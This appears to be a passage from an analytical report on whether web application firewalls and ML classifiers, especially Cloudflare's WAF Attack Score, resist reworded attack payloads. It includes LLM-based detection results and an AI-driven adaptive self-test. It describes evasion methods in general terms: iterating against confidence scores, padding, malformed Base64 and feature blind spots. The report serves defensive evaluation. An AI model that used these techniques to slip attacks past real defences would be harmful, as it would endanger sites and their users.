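The hardened model therefore partly detects traces of the tool, though the published results don't show how much of its block rate depends on them. WAF-A-MoLE had the chance to avoid leaving traces when it attacked the hardened model, but most of its attacks still failed. This suggests that the kinds of change it makes are hard to apply without leaving traces, but it is only weak evidence about other tools. In the earlier study of disguised JavaScript files, training on one tool's output gave almost no protection against another's.

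Some of the traces may come from broken payloads. In the AdvSQLi study, half of WAF-A-MoLE's payloads stopped working after four rounds of changes, and neither version of the ModSec-AdvLearn paper describes checking that the payloads still work. Blocking broken payloads would raise the hardened model's block rate without stopping any real attacks.

The comparison with images is also uneven. WAF-A-MoLE has far less freedom than an attacker who can adjust every pixel of an image, and its changes affect the classifier's input only through a few dozen yes-or-no features, so training can cover the range of attacks more easily. Adversarial training clearly helped against WAF-A-MoLE, but to show that it works better for firewalls than for images, researchers would need to test both against attackers with comparable freedom.

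### Having a language model read the payload

Another approach is to ask a language model what a payload would do. Rewording a payload doesn't change its effect, so a model that understood the effect should give the same answer for every version. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this with four recent Chinese models in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They gave each model 117 working attacks and 75 benign requests, and asked whether each was an exploitable attack. They also sent the same requests to ModSecurity with the CRS at PL 1.

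| Detector | Attacks detected | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 of 117 (95.7%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| GLM 5.2 | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 30 of 75 (40.0%) |
| Kimi K3 | 111 of 117 (94.9%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 of 117 (95.7%) | 21 of 75 (28.0%) |
| ModSecurity with CRS, PL 1 | 113 of 117 (96.6%) | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |

The language models detected about as many attacks as the CRS but raised more false alarms. The sample is too small to rank them all reliably. The CRS's actual false positive rate on such requests could be anywhere from 12.5% to 30.4%, so Qwen's 28% may not be worse. But any of these rates would be far too high for a firewall that blocks requests automatically.

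In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to identify the type of each payload, explain it, say whether it was obfuscated and rate its severity. The models identified the type correctly for 97% to 98% of obfuscated payloads and 91% to 93% of plain ones. This difference doesn't show that obfuscation helped, because the plain group included 40 benign requests, some of which the models mistook for attacks, while the obfuscated group contained only attacks.

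Each model correctly labelled 91 of 92 obfuscated attacks as obfuscated. But the models also gave the same label to 59% to 64% of the plain attacks, so the high detection rate partly reflects a tendency to label anything suspicious as obfuscated. They fully identified the technique in only 49% to 59% of the obfuscated attacks. Two of the models, GLM and Kimi, explained obfuscated attacks slightly less well than plain ones.

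Models that could explain a payload didn't always classify it correctly. In the detection test, the four models together missed eight different attacks. Sun and colleagues then asked all four models to analyse these attacks. Every model correctly identified and explained the same four, though each of those four had earlier been judged not exploitable by at least one model.

Part of the difficulty may come from asking whether a request is exploitable, which depends on the application behind the firewall as well as on the payload. A model could produce a perfect explanation of an SQL injection and still have no way to determine whether the site inserts that field into a query. Asking whether the request contains an attack at all may be more useful for a firewall, although this could increase false alarms.

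Sun and colleagues tested the four detectors on a fixed set of obfuscated variants written by two language models. They did not search for wordings that the detectors would miss, so the detection rates of 95% to 98% don't show how well the detectors would withstand someone who kept rewording an attack until it passed.

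## A production classifier under test: Cloudflare's WAF Attack Score

Researchers built most of the classifiers in the experiments so far, and few of those protected a real website. WAF Attack Score is a commercial product that Cloudflare launched in 2022. By July 2024 it was scoring tens of millions of requests per second, according to Cloudflare's *Making WAF ML models go brrr* (2024). In 2026 the company tested its firewall with AI models that kept rewording their attacks, and found gaps.

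### How the score works

The model gives every request a score from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (probably clean). This scale runs the opposite way from the confidence scores in the earlier experiments. Cloudflare's *Stop attacks before they are known* (2022) lists separate scores for SQL injection, cross-site scripting and remote code execution, in which an attacker makes the server run commands.

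A site's administrator has to write a rule before the score can block anything. The example rule in the 2022 post logs every request that scores below 40. Whether a reworded attack gets through therefore depends partly on the threshold the administrator chooses.

Cloudflare presents the score as a complement to its hand-written rules. The company says more than 700 of these rules are active and its analysts typically release new ones every week.

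The version described in the 2024 post turns a request into features by sliding a three-byte window along the text and counting how often each of several thousand known sequences appears. (An ordinary letter, digit or space is one byte.) It then replaces every run of lowercase letters with a single `#` and counts again. The table shows the second step for three harmless conditions, with `_` standing for a space.

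| Text | After replacement | Three-character sequences |
|---|---|---|
| `price > 10` | `# > 10` | `#_>`, `_>_`, `>_1`, `_10` |
| `cost > 10` | `# > 10` | `#_>`, `_>_`, `>_1`, `_10` |
| `10 < price` | `10 < #` | `10_`, `0_<`, `_<_`, `<_#` |

Changing the column name does not change these counts. Swapping the two sides changes all four sequences, although the first and third conditions mean the same thing. The model can still learn to treat both forms alike, but only with suitable training data.

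The counts also leave out where in the request a sequence appeared. If an attacker moves a long fragment, only the counts of the few sequences at its edges change. Such a classifier should therefore detect attacks that reorder familiar pieces well, but be less reliable when an attack replaces those pieces.

Such simple features suit a system with very little time per request. Cloudflare's *Improving the accuracy of our machine learning WAF* (2022) explains that a firewall in live use limits the company to relatively simple, lightweight models. In 2024 its engineers cut the processing time from 1,519 to 275 microseconds. If each request occupies one processor core for that long, 10 million requests per second would need

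10,000,000 × 0.001519 ≈ 15,200 cores before the change

10,000,000 × 0.000275 = 2,750 cores after it

In Fu and Williams's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about six seconds per request, more than 20,000 times as long as the faster version.

### Learning from the rules' own catches

The training data included millions of attacks that Cloudflare's existing rules had caught. This gives the model plenty of real examples, but Cloudflare acknowledges that rules are likely to label unusual attacks as benign, and a model trained on those labels would learn to do the same.

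The developers varied the data mostly by generating benign examples, because random changes usually break an attack but almost never turn harmless text into one. They rearranged and merged harmless content, inserted suspicious keywords, and built random strings from pieces of code. A string such as `10 WHERE price SELECT >` contains the words of a query but could not run on any database. Training on many such strings teaches the model not to flag a request just because it contains certain words.

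The developers first trained the model on increasingly difficult noise, then on real requests. They also attached noise to real attacks so that an attacker couldn't hide a payload by surrounding it with harmless text.

After these additions, the macro F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.99. Most of that gain came from the benign samples:

| Class | Correctly recognised before | Correctly recognised after |
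|---|---|---|
| Benign | 17% | 100% |
| SQL injection | 96% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94% | 98% |

The earlier model had classified 83% of the benign samples as attacks. Fixing this was essential for a usable firewall, but it provides little evidence of how well the model detects reworded payloads.

Cloudflare reports that advanced fuzzing tools easily bypassed models trained only on real data, while models trained with the additional data were "extremely resistant". It gives no bypass rate for either, but it reports that the model's accuracy rose from 91% to about 97.5% on customer-supplied test sets, which consisted mainly of SQL injection and cross-site scripting payloads that the rules didn't block.

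This is good evidence that the score catches attacks the rules miss. If the rules miss 10% of attacks and the score catches 97.5% of those, only 0.25% get past both. But the customers' payloads were a fixed set, so a high detection rate on them is a poor guide to how the model would do against an attacker who keeps rewording. The earlier model caught 91% of these payloads, but Cloudflare says fuzzing tools could easily get past models trained without the extra data.

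Cloudflare also claims that padding barely affects the score and that the model will catch a six-byte payload inside a 100-kilobyte string. Check Point, a competitor, reported in its 2026 comparison that several vendors' firewalls, including Cloudflare's, failed to inspect large padded payloads fully and let them through. Both reports could be right, because a classifier that recognises a payload in any amount of padding can still miss it if the firewall stops reading before it reaches the payload.

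In an early experiment during the 2022 work, the developers trained language models on real attacks and found them very effective at producing new payloads and disguising old ones. They used the mostly broken output from early in training as difficult benign examples, and later output as attacks. They also suggested that language models could become powerful automated attackers for testing defences.

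### New attacks as rearrangements of old ones

Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (June 2026) argues that detection has to be in place before anyone discovers a vulnerability. The company had aimed to deploy a rule within 12 hours of the first working demonstration of an attack, but it no longer considers that fast enough. The score is supposed to provide this earlier detection because a new SQL injection or remote code execution attack is "almost always a rearrangement of attack shapes the model has seen before".

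The clearest example is from October 2022, when a critical vulnerability emerged in Apache Commons Text, a library for Java programs. According to Cloudflare, its rules did not immediately block the attack, but the model gave it a very low score. A site that already blocked low-scoring requests would have been protected before analysts wrote a rule. The 2024 post also reports success against attacks on a previously unknown flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks.

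Hours before the official advisory, Cloudflare had a rule in place for React2Shell, a flaw in the React web framework that attackers exploited in December 2025. Cloudflare credits that rule and its early contact with the people handling the disclosure, so the example is evidence that the company writes rules quickly rather than evidence for the score.

The first two examples show that the model can recognise attacks on unfamiliar flaws, but they don't test whether it can recognise attacks reworded to evade it. A payload for a new flaw may look much like older attacks because its writer didn't try to disguise it. This may be true of the Java example, since the model's training included attacks on log4j, another Java library with a flaw in how it processes special expressions inside text.

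Examples of individual successes also leave out the failures. A better measure would take every serious web vulnerability disclosed in, say, a year and count how often the score flagged the first real attacks before a rule did. It would also include the score's false positive rate at the threshold used.

Cloudflare considers a language model that adapts its attacks to the firewall more dangerous than one that only produces many of them. A model can write thousands of versions of an attack, but many will share the same underlying pattern, so a rule that catches one will catch the rest. The many repeated payloads in Karakoc and Yilmaz's benchmark fit this description. An adaptive model learns what the firewall blocks and rewrites the payload until it passes.

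Cloudflare makes this argument about hand-written rules, but it also applies to classifiers. WAF-A-MoLE and AdvSQLi both used classifiers' confidence scores to find wordings that the classifiers missed. An outsider attacking a Cloudflare site doesn't see the WAF Attack Score, but a customer with full access to the feature can see it in their site's logs. An attacker could therefore subscribe and practise on their own website. The score's scale of 1 to 99 would hide very small improvements, which could slow such a search considerably.

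### The September 2026 self-test

In September 2026, Cloudflare described a tester, built with frontier AI models, that attacked Cloudflare's own firewall and adjusted each request according to what the firewall had blocked or passed. With the company's authorisation, it tried six categories of attack on a staging site, a separate copy of a website used for testing. It found detection gaps that Cloudflare considered worth fixing.

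Cloudflare's test used both a language model and the kind of feedback that outsiders usually get against a commercial firewall. Of these two methods, Karakoc and Yilmaz's benchmark had used only language models, and AdvSQLi only feedback.

The gaps are in the whole firewall, which combines rules with a classifier, so they don't by themselves show that the classifier failed. A payload might pass because no rule matches it and the model gives it too high a score. The model might also score it correctly on a site where no rule acts on the score, or the firewall might fail to decode the part of the request containing it. Each problem needs a different fix. Analysts can write a missing rule in hours, but changing the model or its threshold can affect legitimate traffic on every site that relies on the score.

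According to the June post, Cloudflare usually writes a rule or another mitigation, releases it, and tests again to make sure the gap is closed. Once ready, a new detection reaches the whole network in under 30 seconds. The attacks a new rule catches become training data, which can later improve the classifier.

Retesting a repaired firewall is most informative if the tester starts from scratch instead of resending the payloads that passed before. Comparing the number of requests needed to find a bypass before and after the repair would then show whether the firewall had become harder to bypass or the repair had only closed one known hole.

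Finding gaps also doesn't show how common they are or how many requests an attacker would need to find one. A tester working with permission on a staging site may not face all the defences that would interrupt a real attack.

On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) also invited security researchers to bypass its firewall in a challenge linked to its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws. Participants must "capture the flag" by retrieving a piece of hidden data from behind the firewall. This has the advantage of checking that a payload still executes, since a broken one won't retrieve anything.

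### The firewall as one layer

In the June post, Cloudflare argues that a site needs several layers of defence, so that an attack that passes one can still fail at the next. It does not claim that its firewall can stop every attack. A request that gets past the firewall does harm only if the application has a flaw that the attacker's input can reach.

This is true, so a bypass rate overstates the share of attacks that succeed. But it is least reassuring for the sites that most need a firewall, such as those using one to cover a known flaw until developers can repair it. Because these sites are already vulnerable, one working payload that gets past the firewall may be enough to compromise them.

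Layers also help less when they miss the same attacks. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the second layer misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. Rules and a classifier trained on attacks the rules caught could easily share mistakes, although they seem to share few on ordinary payloads, judging by the customers' test sets. A layer that relies on different information is more likely to stop what the others miss.

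One such layer is API Shield, which accepts only valid requests to an API, the interface through which programs exchange data with a site. It takes its description of a valid request from the API's definition or from past traffic. Cloudflare argues that this cancels out an AI model's advantage, because none of a thousand new variations of an attack would fit the description.

API Shield is in effect an allowlist, so how far Cloudflare's argument holds depends on how narrow the description of each field is. For a field that accepts customer reviews, the description may specify little more than "text up to 2,000 characters", which a reworded attack would satisfy. The argument is right about fields with a strict format, like those that defeated ML-Driven at the financial institution, but too optimistic about free text.

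Bot Management, another layer, estimates the likelihood that a program sent a request, using signs such as whether the client behaves like a real browser. Because it doesn't need to recognise the payload, it is a sensible defence against an adaptive search, and Cloudflare says that AI models probing a well-defended site are often more conspicuous than a careful human would be. It offers less protection against someone who has already found a working payload elsewhere and needs to send it only once.

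Other layers limit the damage after an attacker gets in. Cloudflare checks an employee's identity and permissions on every request to an internal tool, so access to one tool doesn't give access to the others. When an engineer released a misconfigured tool, only that tool was exposed.

On 21 October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced "full transaction detection", which matches each request with the application's response. The company says this can reveal successful exploits and exposed data that a firewall inspecting only requests may miss.

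The approach is promising because rewording an attack changes its text but not its effect. If a request makes a product page that normally returns one item return the whole customer table, the response looks suspicious however the request was worded.

Some attacks, however, leave little trace in the response. An attack that deletes a record may produce an ordinary confirmation page, and the record is already gone when the firewall inspects that page. In stored cross-site scripting, the application may confirm that it has saved a comment, then send the script to victims later in responses to their own requests. Matching requests with responses therefore works best against attacks that extract data, and it may often detect an attack without preventing it.

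Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the layered view because it sells most of the layers. In its June post, the company says that it built its defences almost entirely from its own products and that customers can buy every layer. It published the September self-test on the same day as *Adaptive application security for the AI era* (2026), which introduced a new framework for its security services. Cloudflare has openly acknowledged such incentives. In a post based on a 2023 conference talk, it included itself among the vendors that like to boast and wrote that "bigger numbers and scarier stats are great ways to justify expensive investments".

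The general advice to use several defences doesn't depend on Cloudflare's word, because OWASP also treats a firewall as a temporary substitute for repairing the code. Cloudflare's report of gaps in its own firewall is fairly credible because the company is admitting a weakness in its product. Its favourable claims, such as the model's resistance to fuzzing, need outside confirmation. Outside tests have found many payloads that pass Cloudflare's firewall, but the two largest tests may not have used the Attack Score.

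### Evidence from real attacks

So far, researchers and vendors have done all the rewording. It is harder to establish how much rewording attackers do. In 2022, Cloudflare described most freely available samples of real attacks as fairly trivial payloads generated by scanning tools. Attackers who scan the whole internet for easy targets have little reason to spend effort on a well-defended site.

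AI may reduce that effort. Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (13 November 2026) warns that platforms such as ARTEX, which use AI to coordinate penetration tests, have become increasingly powerful and enable effective attacks on exposed infrastructure. Such attacks don't necessarily involve getting past a classifier, since a tool can also succeed by quickly finding unpatched servers with no firewall in front of them.

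The log4j episode is closer to the rewording in the experiments. Cloudflare had to update its rules frequently because people kept finding bypasses by changing known attack patterns. The company doesn't say how many of these came from attackers and how many from researchers. The episode shows that variants can appear quickly enough to force repeated repairs to a live firewall. It happened before WAF Attack Score became generally available, so it is evidence about rules rather than the classifier.

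A similar problem arose in November 2026 with a flaw called Java4Shell. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects vendors' announcements, records that on 18 November Cloudflare issued an emergency release with six rules for malformed Base64 input linked to the flaw. Some programs decode Base64 even when it contains errors, so a malformed attack may still work while looking different to a firewall. Cloudflare set the rules to log requests instead of blocking them because of the risk of false positives. The release shows that Cloudflare took these variants seriously, though vendors also write rules for variants that no attacker has used yet.

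Check Point cites React2Shell as a real attack that showed the limits of signature-based firewalls, and describes how padding can get the attack past them. Padding can defeat a firewall without any change to the payload, so this is evidence that attacks can evade firewalls but not that rewording helps them do so. Check Point's account contrasts with Cloudflare's statement that a rule was already protecting customers before the advisory.

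Successful rewording is easy to overlook because a firewall's log of blocked requests contains only the failed attempts, and the version that worked is among millions of requests classed as legitimate. To identify a case, an investigator would have to find a series of blocked payloads, connect it to a later request that passed, and confirm that this request carried out the same attack. Making that connection is harder if the attacker sent the failed attempts from other addresses or to a different website.

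Cloudflare is unusually well placed to look for such cases. It estimates that it handles about a fifth of the web, and says it can see in real time which payloads are mutating. It could count how often a series of blocked variants ends in one that passes, and how often the WAF Attack Score would have stopped that last request. It could also match requests with responses to check how many of those attacks worked.
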